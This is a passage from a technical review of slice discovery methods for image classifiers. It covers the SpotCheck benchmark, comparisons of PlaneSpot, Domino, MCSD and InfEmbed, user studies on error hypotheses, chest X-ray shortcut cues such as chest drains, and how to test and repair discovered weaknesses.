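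VISLIX clusters only the errors, so a group of motorcycle errors could form just because motorcycles are common in the images. To check whether the detector is weak on a group, VISLIX adds nearby correct detections to it and calculates precision and recall. UMAP has more room to arrange points in ten dimensions than in two, but an analyst cannot view a ten-dimensional projection directly.

### SpotCheck

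Nobody has a complete list of a classifier's weak slices on ordinary photographs, so nobody can count how many a method missed or know whether an unexpected group is a false alarm. Plumb and colleagues built a benchmark called SpotCheck, in which they planted the weaknesses themselves.

SpotCheck generates simple pictures with squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or speckled background. The objects vary in size, colour and texture. A ResNet-18 learns to predict whether a picture contains a square. SpotCheck plants a weak slice by choosing a combination of properties, such as "orange striped squares with text on a speckled background", and giving every matching training picture the wrong label. The test pictures keep their correct labels. The resulting networks correctly classified about 99% of pictures outside the planted slices and almost none inside them.

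The main test used 100 configurations, each with its own set of pictures, planted slices and network. The pictures varied in six to eight properties, and each network had one to three planted slices, defined by five to seven properties. The slice discovery methods received only test pictures with squares and could return up to ten groups. The team had chosen the main setting of each method using 20 other configurations.

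For a returned group G and a planted slice S, precision is the share of the group that comes from the slice:

precision(G, S) = |G ∩ S| / |G|.

The group belongs to the slice if its precision is at least 0.8. A method discovers the slice if the groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. This rule allows for a method that returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" separately, because a person could combine the two into "zebras".

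The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that a method discovers. The false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that don't belong to any planted slice. The team counted only the top-ranked groups needed to account for the method's discoveries, so that a method wasn't penalised for filling up its list.

Suppose a planted slice contains 100 images, and a method returns three groups that do not overlap, in this order:

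| Group | Images | From the planted slice | Precision | Belongs to the slice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | Yes |

Groups 1 and 3 together contain 81 of the 100 images, so the method discovers the slice. If there are no other planted slices, the discovery rate is 1 and the false discovery rate is one third.

Plumb and colleagues also planted weaknesses in networks trained on photographs. With COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the task was to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture, and a planted slice might be "zebras" or "elephants with people". Wrong training labels did not always produce a weakness here, so the team kept only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the network's detection rate was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each planted slice than outside it. They also lowered both thresholds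 to 0.5. With OpenImages, the task was to tell birds from other animals, and each planted slice was a kind of bird. They kept the precision threshold at 0.5 but required a method to find only 30% of a slice.

| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
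| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The false discovery rates exclude configurations in which a method discovered nothing, so methods that often fail, such as Barlow, look better than they should. There is no false discovery rate for photographs, because a network trained on them also has natural weaknesses, and a group outside the planted slices may be one of these.

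PlaneSpot has the highest discovery rate in every column, but its lead over Domino on photographs is uncertain. The gap is 0.10 on COCO and 0.04 on OpenImages, and each rate has a standard error of 0.05. More important for an analyst, PlaneSpot missed about half the planted slices on COCO, even though a group counted as a discovery if only half its images came from the slice.

### Which weaknesses the methods miss

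Every method did worse when a network had more planted slices. In the SpotCheck images, every method except Spotlight also found fewer of the narrower slices, those defined by more properties. All four methods had more trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image.

These effects were harder to test on COCO because the networks learned narrow slices less reliably. Among the slices they did learn, 54% were narrow when the team had planted one slice per network, but only 40% when it had planted three. Plumb and colleagues therefore created more configurations, varying only the number of slices or only their narrowness, and both effects remained. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when there was a single broad weakness, and PlaneSpot did better when there were several.

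These results are a problem for analysts, who don't know how many weaknesses a classifier has and may care most about a narrow one, such as a rare form of a disease. Not knowing the weaknesses in advance also makes the method hard to tune, because an analyst with real photographs has no planted slices to tune on. Even with planted slices, two minimum sizes for Spotlight gave the same average discovery rate on the tuning configurations but performed very differently on slices defined by five, six and seven properties.

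The choice of features affects the results as much as the clustering does. Domino's discovery rate on the SpotCheck pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.80 when Plumb and colleagues ran it on the classifier's own features instead of CLIP's. The SpotCheck pictures contain shapes such as striped squares, which are unlike most of the pictures that CLIP learned from.

On real images, the evidence favours using features from a separate model. Eyuboglu and colleagues created weak slices by making a kind of image rare in the training data, mislabelling some of its images, or introducing a misleading correlation. They measured precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten highest-ranked images that come from the true slice. On natural images, Domino averaged nearly 15 percentage points higher with CLIP features than with the classifier's own. The gap was much smaller for correlations, probably because a classifier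 that relies on a misleading cue has to encode that cue in its own features.

Eyuboglu and colleagues included a much simpler baseline, which returns the cells of the confusion matrix as groups, and it beat Domino on correlation slices. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs mainly by the chest drain used to treat them. The patients it misses will then mostly be those without a drain, so the cell for missed cases is already close to the weak slice. For rare and mislabelled kinds of natural image, where the cause is less visible in the confusion matrix, Domino's precision-at-10 was 0.64. The next best method, GEORGE, reached about 0.31 with the same CLIP features.

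### What the projection contributes

To find out whether PlaneSpot depends on scvis, Plumb and colleagues replaced the projection and left the other steps unchanged. They used 50 separate SpotCheck configurations and the COCO networks:

| Projection | Dimensions | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 2 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| t-SNE | 2 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| scvis | 2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
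| scvis | 4 | 0.86 | Not tested |
| scvis | 8 | 0.66 | Not tested |
| scvis | 16 | 0.53 | Not tested |

t-SNE and scvis were equally good, and both beat PCA. This supports the advice to use t-SNE or UMAP for finding clusters, although UMAP was not among the projections tested. The distortion in t-SNE's map did not stop the method from finding most of the planted slices in the simple pictures.

Extra dimensions made the results worse, although they should preserve more of the original features. The clustering step may be responsible. If each Gaussian has a full covariance matrix, its centre and shape need 9 parameters for two map coordinates plus confidence, but 170 for sixteen coordinates plus confidence. The Bayesian information criterion penalizes each parameter, so it would tend to favour fewer, larger clusters, which can absorb a small weak slice.

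The decline from 0.85 to 0.53 therefore does not mean that two dimensions contain more information than sixteen. Domino reached 0.80 with the classifier's own features and no two-dimensional map. PlaneSpot's 0.88 on the same configurations is about two standard errors higher, so the map helped somewhat, or at least did not lower the score.

Adding confidence made a larger difference than the choice of projection. On the 20 tuning configurations, the discovery rate was 0.57 with map positions alone and 0.95 with a confidence weight of 0.025. Larger weights gave 0.88 and 0.87. The team picked the best of these values, so 0.95 is somewhat optimistic, but the gain is too large for that choice to explain.

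With a weight of 0.025, the difference between complete confidence in the recorded class and none counts as a distance of only 2.5% of the map's width. This can still be enough to separate two groups, because a Gaussian cluster can be very thin in one direction. An analyst working by eye can do the equivalent by colouring the points by the classifier's confidence in the recorded class.

### Groups that the clustering merges

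Methods most often failed by putting two planted slices into the same group. In the configurations where PlaneSpot missed at least one slice, an average of 57% of the images in the missed slices were in these merged groups. Most of the rest were in groups with too many images from outside any planted slice.

To find out whether the map or the clustering caused the merging, Plumb and colleagues inspected the ten configurations where it was heaviest. In eight of them, the planted slices were easy to separate by eye on the scvis map, so the mixture model had merged groups that the projection kept apart. This is encouraging for analysts who read maps themselves, but the team had chosen these cases because of the merging and knew which slices it had planted. An analyst without that knowledge might well see one cluster.

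Maps of natural photographs show other ways in which a weak slice can differ from a bell-shaped cluster. Plumb and colleagues made scvis maps for several classes with weaknesses that earlier research had reported, and coloured the points by the classifier's confidence:

- Ties without people were spread over several groups, one of which contained cats wearing ties. A clustering method would probably return these groups separately, and someone would have to recognise what they have in common.
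- Frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster.
- For baseball gloves, confidence fell gradually towards a region of pictures taken away from baseball fields. Many pictures just outside that region did show a baseball field, but the classifier had low confidence in them too, so the weakness had no clear edge.
- For tiger cats, the map did not reveal the reported weakness on pictures other than close-ups of the face. It did show that grey cats indoors were separate from grey cats outdoors.

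These maps show training images, on which a network usually does better than on new ones. They also come from a search for known weaknesses, except for the "library" class, which a colleague chose. In that class, the classifier had low confidence on pictures of library exteriors and single bookshelves. The low confidence on bookshelves may reflect a labelling problem, because ImageNet also has a class called "bookcase".

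### Are planted weaknesses realistic?

SpotCheck's planted slices are probably easier to find than natural ones. When every orange striped square of a certain kind is labeled "no square", the network learns to classify these pictures differently from other squares. Their feature vectors therefore have to lie on the other side of the decision boundary, which gives a projection of the penultimate layer a large difference to preserve. A natural weakness may only lower accuracy from 95% to 75%, leaving most of the slice on the correct side.

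Plumb and colleagues tried less drastic ways of planting errors in 50 configurations. When they mislabelled half the images in each slice instead of all of them, the networks learned the intended weaknesses in 36 configurations. When they mislabelled 30%, the networks did so in five. Leaving the slice out of the training data never worked, because the networks classified the unfamiliar combinations well anyway. The team chose complete mislabelling because it was the only method that worked every time. They say it is still unknown whether planted weaknesses differ from natural ones in ways that affect the results.

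The researchers also designed the benchmark and the winning method. They tuned all four methods on the same configurations and published their code, but they could still have unintentionally built a benchmark that suits their method. In SpotCheck, for example, accuracy is close to zero throughout a planted slice, which makes confidence an unusually clear signal.

### A comparison by another group

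Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, reached a very different ranking. They used 886 publicly available settings from the benchmark of Eyuboglu and colleagues, each with a trained ResNet-18, and asked each method to find the slice on which the network did worst. The table gives precision-at-10 for the three types of weakness:

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare kind of image | Wrong labels |
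|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% |
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% |
| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% |

PlaneSpot came last in every column. Several differences from SpotCheck could explain this. Yu and colleagues gave all the methods CLIP features, whereas Plumb and colleagues designed PlaneSpot for the classifier's own features. The weaknesses were also milder, with at most 30% wrong labels in a slice, so confidence would have been less useful for finding them. Finally, only one slice counted per setting, and Domino had also beaten PlaneSpot on COCO under that condition when the slice was broad. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but it shows that PlaneSpot's lead depends on the test.

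MCSD, the new method from Yu and colleagues, does not use a map or a mixture model. It links each image to its ten nearest neighbours among the feature vectors and then chooses a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for every image to maximise

Σ_i w_i ℓ_i + λ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j q_ij,

where ℓ_i is the loss and q_ij is 1 if image j is one of the ten nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a set share of the images, such as 5%. The images with the highest weights form the slice.

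The second term rewards slices whose members are neighbours. With λ = 1, an isolated error with a loss of 3 adds 3 to the total. An error with a loss of 1 adds 9 if it and each of four images already in the slice are among each other's nearest neighbours, because each of the four pairs counts in both directions. MCSD would therefore select the grouped error over the isolated one, despite its lower loss.

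In a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, a classifier trained to recognise blond hair was right on 76% of the people labelled blond. Its accuracy was 34% on the group found by MCSD, and all the pictures sampled from that group showed men. Its accuracy on Domino's group was similar, at 35%, but that group was less clear because it contained both men and women. On PlaneSpot's group, its accuracy was 68%, only slightly below that for the whole class.

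Yu and colleagues then expanded the training data with pictures that matched MCSD's groups and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst of the dataset's annotated groups rose from 38% to 60%, but only to 42% when they added the same number of random pictures instead. This comparison is better evidence that a discovered slice is useful than a high coherence score, although the team relied on the existing annotations to pick out the blond men.

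Yu and colleagues' comparison of feature maps is a weaker argument for MCSD, because t-SNE can draw clear clusters from weakly separated data. They note that t-SNE and UMAP show much clearer clusters than PCA does for the same features, and take this as a sign that links between neighbours capture coherence better than ordinary distances do. The benchmark results are more convincing, although here too the researchers tested their own method.

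Precision-at-10 gives a method full marks if its top ten images are right, even if it misses hundreds of others in the slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work has mostly reported precision because recall, which would count the missed images, depends heavily on how one matches returned groups to true slices. Plumb and colleagues describe a case in which the true slice was "people wearing glasses" but Domino's top images showed men wearing glasses. A reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier has a problem with men.

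### Using the groups

Recent methods focus more on giving each group a meaning. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues that developers who receive a cluster without a stated meaning don't know which new images to collect. Its method therefore searches along properties chosen in advance, which makes the results easier to act on but misses any property that nobody included. *CB-SLICE* (2026) also uses concepts to describe slices, and compares its descriptions with those of Domino and Bias-to-Text, a method that extracts keywords from automatic captions of misclassified images.

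An analyst with a map can start most easily with the confusion matrix, which may already show a misleading correlation. The next step is to run an automatic method within each class of interest, once with the classifier's own features and once with an outside model's. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. Yu and colleagues report that on 3,056 CelebA pictures, Domino took about one second, PlaneSpot 7 seconds, Spotlight 17 and MCSD 39.

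The analyst can then colour the map by group and compare it with the map coloured by confidence. If one group covers two separate patches of low confidence, the method may have merged two weaknesses, and the analyst should look at each patch separately. Asking for too many clusters is safer than asking for too few, because the analyst can easily combine "ties on cats" with "ties on teddy bears", while a merged group may look like a random collection of errors.

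The error rate of a returned group, like that of a hand-drawn loop, is biased upward and needs checking on new images. Domino and PlaneSpot can assign new images to their clusters, but both normally use the prediction or its confidence to do this. New errors would then tend to be assigned to the error cluster, keeping its error rate high. To avoid this, the analyst can assign the new images using only their features or map positions, and then count the errors.

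## Explaining a group of errors and testing the explanation

A slice discovery method returns a set of images. To act on it, someone has to turn the set into a statement that also covers other images, such as "the classifier is weak on cats in kennels". *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of engineers who conclude that a self-driving car's detector misses stop signs in snow. Their company might collect more pictures in snowy regions or delay the launch there. If the detector works just as well in snow, the effort is wasted, and retraining on the new pictures could make the detector worse elsewhere.

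### Descriptions by people and by vision-language models

People usually explain a group of errors by looking at the images and naming what they share. A vision-language model, which handles pictures and text together, can do this faster. Domino, for example, picks a phrase from a prepared list by comparing CLIP's vector for each phrase with the average vector of the group. *HiBug2* (2025) uses the name "slice-then-tag" for methods that form groups before describing them.

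Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried a newer version on photographs of dogs and military vehicles:

1. Compute a feature vector for each image with a CLIP model.
2. Subtract the average vector of the image's class, so that the remainder mainly reflects the surroundings.
3. Reduce the results to ten dimensions with UMAP and group them with HDBSCAN.
4. Put ten images from each group into a collage and ask the model GPT-5 mini for the five most important things they have in common.

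The subtraction worked well for the dogs. Before the subtraction, photographs of the same breed lay close together (silhouette score 0.64). Afterwards the breeds were mixed (−0.13), and groups such as dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture appeared.

The method found nine groups among 887 test photographs but left 53% of the photographs ungrouped. In a manual check, the leading words of eight descriptions fitted 79% to 100% of the images.

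A description can fit a group of images without explaining the errors in it. The classifier was right on 90% of all the test photographs but on only 71% of the smallest group, which had 14. GPT-5 mini described that group as having centred subjects, similar poses, cluttered backgrounds, low resolution or blur, and varied lighting. Clutter is an unlikely cause, because the descriptions of the dog-show group and the ungrouped photographs also mention it, and the classifier was right on 93% and 91% of those. The classifier may also not be worse on the smallest group at all. Ten correct predictions out of 14 are compatible with a true accuracy of 45% to 88%. The classifier would do this badly on about 4% of random samples of 14 photographs, and looking at nine groups raises the chance of finding a low figure by luck.

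A description can also omit an obvious cause. In a set of 289 vehicle pictures from three videos, one group came almost entirely from the video with the poorest footage, and the classifier labelled only 44% of that group correctly. The generated description listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but not image quality. Recording which video each picture came from would have been more useful.

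Such descriptions cannot establish which shared property, if any, caused the errors, because the prompt covers only what the images have in common, not how the misclassified ones differ from the rest.

### Grouping errors by the training images behind them

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, look for causes in the training set. They want the errors in a group to be wrong for the same reason, and they define the reason by the training images that helped or harmed each prediction. Their method, InfEmbed, uses influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image x would change if the network were retrained without a training image t:

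I(t, x) = g(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x).

Here g(x) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on x responds to a small change in each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The value is positive if t helps the network with x and negative if t makes the network do worse on x.

Every test image has one influence value per training image, which makes the full list too long to cluster easily. InfEmbed therefore compresses each gradient into a vector μ of about 100 numbers, chosen so that

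I(t, x) ≈ μ(t) · μ(x).

It then divides the test images into groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of several group averages.

A simplified case illustrates what makes two errors similar. If only the final layer's weights count and H is left out, the similarity of two images is

g(x) · g(x′) = (r · r′)(z · z′),

where z is the feature vector and r is the recorded label minus the predicted probabilities. Take the invented cat at (1.0, 1.2), which the classifier calls a dog with probability 0.60. With the classes in the order cat and dog, its r is (1, 0) − (0.40, 0.60) = (0.60, −0.60). The image labelled "cat" at (0.2, 2.0) has r = (0.97, −0.97), and the similarity between the two is 1.17 × 2.6, or about 3.0. A correctly classified cat at (2.0, 1.0) has r = (0.12, −0.12). Its features have a larger dot product with those of the first cat, 3.2, but the similarity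 is only 0.14 × 3.2, or about 0.5. The two errors therefore tend to end up in the same group. A dog mistaken for a cat has an r that points the opposite way, so it tends to go elsewhere.

On natural images from the benchmark of Eyuboglu and colleagues, InfEmbed's precision-at-10 was 0.65 for rare kinds of image, against 0.40 for Domino. Its lead was smaller for misleading correlations (0.55 against 0.45) and wrong labels (0.67 against 0.60). On a partial copy of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found a slightly larger share of the planted slices than PlaneSpot (0.91 against 0.85), but its false discovery rate was higher (0.15 against 0.07).

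InfEmbed can also list a group's "opponents", the training images that most increased the group's loss. For a ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images, one group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, which few people would expect to fail together. All the displayed opponents contained a clock hand, which the researchers think the network confuses with a snake.

In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unchanged. In all three cases, InfEmbed found a group of errors from that age group, and about 80% of the group's opponents carried the added mark. The harm these images did is informative because training images of the same class would normally help. But every training image from that age group had the mark, so the list of opponents alone does not show whether the harm came from the mark or from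 something else those images shared.

The analyst still has to work out which feature of the opponents matters. The method also cannot find a weakness that is absent from the test images. Its influence values are estimates because it does not retrain the network without each training image.

### Grouping images by the evidence the classifier uses

Bäuerle and colleagues used UMAP to project saliency maps, also called relevance maps. Grouping these maps instead of the images themselves can reveal images for which the classifier relies on the same region.

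The approach is best known from research on "Clever Hans" classifiers, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the relevance maps for each class. In some photographs of horses, the relevance was concentrated on a copyright tag near the edge. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier predicted "horse".

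Those horse photographs were correctly classified, so a search limited to errors would have missed them. Relevance maps can thus expose a weakness before it causes errors in the available data. But they show only where the evidence is. If a map highlights a cat's face, the classifier could be using its shape, its colour or the bars in front of it. Grouping can also fail if the same cue appears in different places, because maps compared pixel by pixel will then look different. Pasting the tag onto another picture gave stronger evidence than the cluster did.

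### How a selected group can mislead

A description can fit every image in a group of errors without explaining the errors. In an example from Plumb and colleagues, a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people, and a method returns only the 10% it gets wrong. "Zebras with people" describes that whole group, but if the classifier is also right on 90% of other zebras, it has no particular weakness on zebras with people.

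This selection effect arises because the methods use losses, predictions or confidence to find groups with many errors, so correctly classified members of the same slice tend to end up in another group. An analyst who draws a loop tightly around the errors on a map also tends to leave those members out.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) distinguishes a group with many errors from a complete slice, which contains every image that fits a description. A group with many errors can suggest an explanation, but testing it requires a complete slice. To test the explanation for the zebras, the analyst needs all the pictures that show zebras with people, or a sample of those pictures chosen without regard to the predictions.

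### How often people's explanations are correct

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people draw correct conclusions from such groups. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO's everyday scenes, without planting any weaknesses. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took the four highest-ranked groups from each of Domino and PlaneSpot. As a baseline, they added four random samples of misclassified images per object, for a total of 60 groups.

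The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, and three participants saw each group. For each group, they first saw the network's accuracy on the class and 40 random images from that class, and then the group's 20 highest-ranked images, with a red border around each misclassified image. They did not know which method had produced the group. They wrote one hypothesis describing where the network does badly, marked the images that fitted it, and rated how hard it was to write. This gave 180 hypotheses.

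To check a hypothesis, the team ranked images of the same class by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80, and kept up to 40 that matched. They compared the network's accuracy on these with its accuracy on the 100 images most similar to a plain description such as "a photo of broccoli". They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 percentage points lower. They could not find the required 15 matching images for 44 hypotheses, which left 136 to test.

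Of those, 70 (51%) were correct. The last two columns of the table give the results of alternative checks:

| Source of the group | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with the whole class | Correct, with a different image search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |

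In the main check, Domino's gain over random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but PlaneSpot's was not (p = 0.38). The p-values may be somewhat too small, because the tests treat the hypotheses as independent even though each person wrote several and three people described each group.

The groups from both methods were easier to describe than the random errors, and more of their images fitted the description. But for these groups, the number of images that fitted did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct. The rank correlation between that number and the actual drop in accuracy was 0.08 (p = 0.47). When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. The selection effect is a plausible reason, because every image in a group can fit the description even if the group consists mostly of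 the fitting images that the classifier got wrong.

People also described the same images differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one they described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions differed. Several people should therefore describe each group independently, so that the analyst can test each distinct description.

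Domino outperformed PlaneSpot here, the reverse of their order in Plumb and colleagues' tests with planted weaknesses on COCO. The check may have favoured Domino because it used CLIP to find matching images, and Domino forms its groups from CLIP's features. The difference between the two methods was also not quite significant in the main check (p = 0.06).

The participants were students judging everyday objects, and Johnson and colleagues note that specialists such as doctors might interpret the groups differently. Even so, more than a quarter of the testable hypotheses from Domino's groups were wrong, and how well a description fit its group did not indicate which ones.

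### Image grids and maps

The participants in that study saw grids of images but no map. Several said they would have liked to see more examples or look up other images to check their description. An interactive map makes this easier, but it is unclear whether it leads to more correct explanations. Plumb and colleagues pointed out that nobody had systematically compared showing people a map with clustering the images automatically.

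The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks. *DendroMap* (2022) reports a study in which 20 students explored CIFAR-100 images with two displays of the same hidden-layer features: a t-SNE map rearranged into a grid, and a treemap, which divides the screen into nested boxes of similar images. With each display, students looked for one wrong label among the misclassified images of a class. The researchers judged 12 of the 20 choices reasonable with the t-SNE grid and 15 of the 20 with the treemap. This difference is too small to show which display is better, and the students took about equally long with both. The study did not compare either display with a plain list of errors.

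*Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples* (2023) reports more encouraging results for Sprite, a tool that includes a scatter plot. Sprite's users found more misclassified images and a wider variety of error patterns than users of a baseline version, and they found some rare patterns that the baseline group missed. The researchers suggest that the scatter plot may have helped. However, a longer list of suggested patterns, such as motion blur or missing colour, may contain more wrong ones.

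In a test of another visual tool, *ESCAPE* (2023), all 11 users correctly judged how badly a class was misclassified, compared with one of 11 who had a confusion matrix and a list of images. Both of these studies compared whole tools, so neither isolates the effect of a map. A study could isolate it by giving two groups the same images and features, giving only one group a map, and testing both groups' explanations on new images.

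### Testing an explanation on new images

Suppose an analyst looks at a cluster of errors and suspects that the classifier is weak on cats in kennels. Its accuracy on all cats is 80%. The analyst gathers 40 new pictures of cats in kennels, and the classifier is right on 22 of them, or 55%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 70%, which excludes 80%. If the true accuracy were 80%, the classifier would get 22 or fewer right about three times in 10,000. The classifier is therefore weaker on these pictures, but the gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 40 percentage points. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many pictures.

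If the classifier had been right on 34 of the 40, the interval would be 71% to 93%, and the explanation would have little support, no matter how low the classifier's accuracy was in the original cluster.

The result means little unless the analyst decides what counts as a match before looking at the predictions. Johnson and colleagues wrote a guide for deciding this. For example, an image matched "people feeding a giraffe" only if at least one person was visible and the food was in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. Their annotators did not know the network's error rate on the images. Some descriptions are too vague to test as written, such as "stop signs far away from the camera", which needs a definition of "far away".

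The measured accuracy can also depend on how the analyst finds the images. The network in that study recognised broccoli in 88% of the images that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli images. CLIP probably ranks clear, unobstructed views higher, which are also easier for the network to recognise. For five sample descriptions, accuracy on the matching images was 47% with one CLIP search and 30% with another that selected images closer to the description than to the class name. The second search found more matching images but may have selected unusually hard ones.

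The safest approach is to take a random sample of the class, mark which images have the property, and compare the classifier's accuracy on images with and without it. If the property is too rare for this, the analyst can use the same kind of search to find images with the property and images without it, so that any bias in the search affects both sets.

Testing ten explanations also requires a stricter standard than testing one. If all ten were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. *GH-ESD* treats each candidate slice as a hypothesis and checks it statistically during the search.

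Low accuracy on cats in kennels does not establish that kennels cause the errors. Kennel pictures may be darker, or the bars may hide part of the cat. The analyst can test these explanations by comparing accuracy on cats in bright and dark kennels, and on cats behind bars in other places. The analyst can also change one thing in a picture, such as the background, and see whether the prediction changes. The edit should be subtle, because the classifier might otherwise respond to traces of the editing. Johnson and colleagues also recommend looking for counterexamples, such as kennel pictures that the classifier gets right, because people tend to look for images that confirm what they already believe.

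### Chest drains and ECG cables

Olesen and colleagues used slice discovery to investigate why chest X-ray classifiers do better for one sex than the other, a gap that earlier research had found even when the training set contained equal numbers of men and women. Breast shadows did not explain the gap.

The researchers trained networks to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air around it, and compared the groups on which they did best and worst. The groups differed in how many X-rays showed a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. This suggested that the networks were partly detecting the treatment. The networks were consistently more confident that a pneumothorax was present when a drain was visible, in two datasets, in both sexes, and in patients with and without the condition. The paper's description of which groups had more drains is the opposite of what this explanation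 predicts, perhaps because of an error in the text, so the confidence comparison is clearer evidence than the difference between groups.

The share of patients with a drain differed between men and women. In one dataset, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In the other, CheXpert, the rates among patients with pneumothorax were almost equal, but 23.0% of men without it had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women.

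If drains caused the performance gap, the gap should shrink when drains are equally common in both sexes. Olesen and colleagues therefore measured the AUC for men and women on two versions of the CheXpert test set. The difference between the sexes was significant with the natural share of drains (p < 0.001) but not with equal shares (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains account for most of the gap. The test supports this conclusion, though a non-significant difference may still be real. The groups also differed in which other diseases the patients had, and non-experts provided some of the drain labels.

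The explanation for atelectasis, which involves ECG cables, is less certain. Among patients without the condition, cables were much more common in the worst group than in the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of the sample from the worst group and 99% of the sample from the best. Both results fit a network that treats cables as a sign of disease. But they come from the two extremes of the ranking, and the researchers labelled the cables themselves without specialist training. They also did not repeat the test with cables equally common in both sexes, so cables remain a possible explanation for the performance gap between the sexes.

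Both cues were visible in the picture to someone looking for them, but Olesen and colleagues caution that other cues may not be. Records could help in those cases, so *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* adds reports and patient metadata to the images.

### Repair and re-measurement

The right repair depends on the cause. If wrong training labels caused the error, fixing it requires correcting those labels and retraining the classifier. InfEmbed's opponents are a good place to start looking for them. Correcting only the held-out labels changes the measured accuracy but not the classifier.

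If a kind of image is rare in the training data, collecting more of it may help. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with CelebA, adding pictures that matched the discovered slices improved accuracy on the worst group far more than adding random pictures did. Adding random pictures is a useful control because any extra data or a new training run could change the result.

When the cause is a misleading cue, such as a chest drain in X-rays of collapsed lungs, the training data should include treated and untreated patients with the condition, as well as patients who have a drain but no longer have a collapsed lung. Adding only X-rays of treated patients could strengthen the network's reliance on the drain. Olesen and colleagues argue that a repair aimed at the cause is better than forcing equal performance between groups, which often worsens results for the group that was doing well. If no repair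 works, the remaining option is not to use the classifier on such images.

Retraining can alter predictions on every kind of image, so the analyst has to measure the other slices again. Plumb and colleagues cite research by Li and colleagues in which techniques that fixed one weakness often worsened others. Suppose the analyst adds many pictures of cats in kennels to the training set but no dogs in kennels. The network may learn that a kennel means "cat". In an invented test set of 1,000 images, the result could be:

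| Slice | Images | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats in kennels | 50 | 28 (56%) | 40 (80%) |
| Dogs in kennels | 150 | 138 (92%) | 126 (84%) |
| Other cats | 400 | 340 (85%) | 340 (85%) |
| Other dogs | 400 | 360 (90%) | 360 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 866 (86.6%) | 866 (86.6%) |

The repair reduced errors on the cat images it targeted, but it added as many errors on dog images as it removed. Overall accuracy is unchanged, so the change shows up only in the figures for each slice. Adding images of dogs in kennels to the training set as well might have prevented the new errors.

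The second measurement should be made on images that were not used to find the weakness or choose the repair. Results on small slices also vary between training runs, so retraining with several random seeds is worthwhile before crediting the repair. The repair may create a new weakness that is not on the list of known slices, which is a reason to search for error clusters again. That search requires a new map, because retraining changes the hidden-layer features on which the old map was based.
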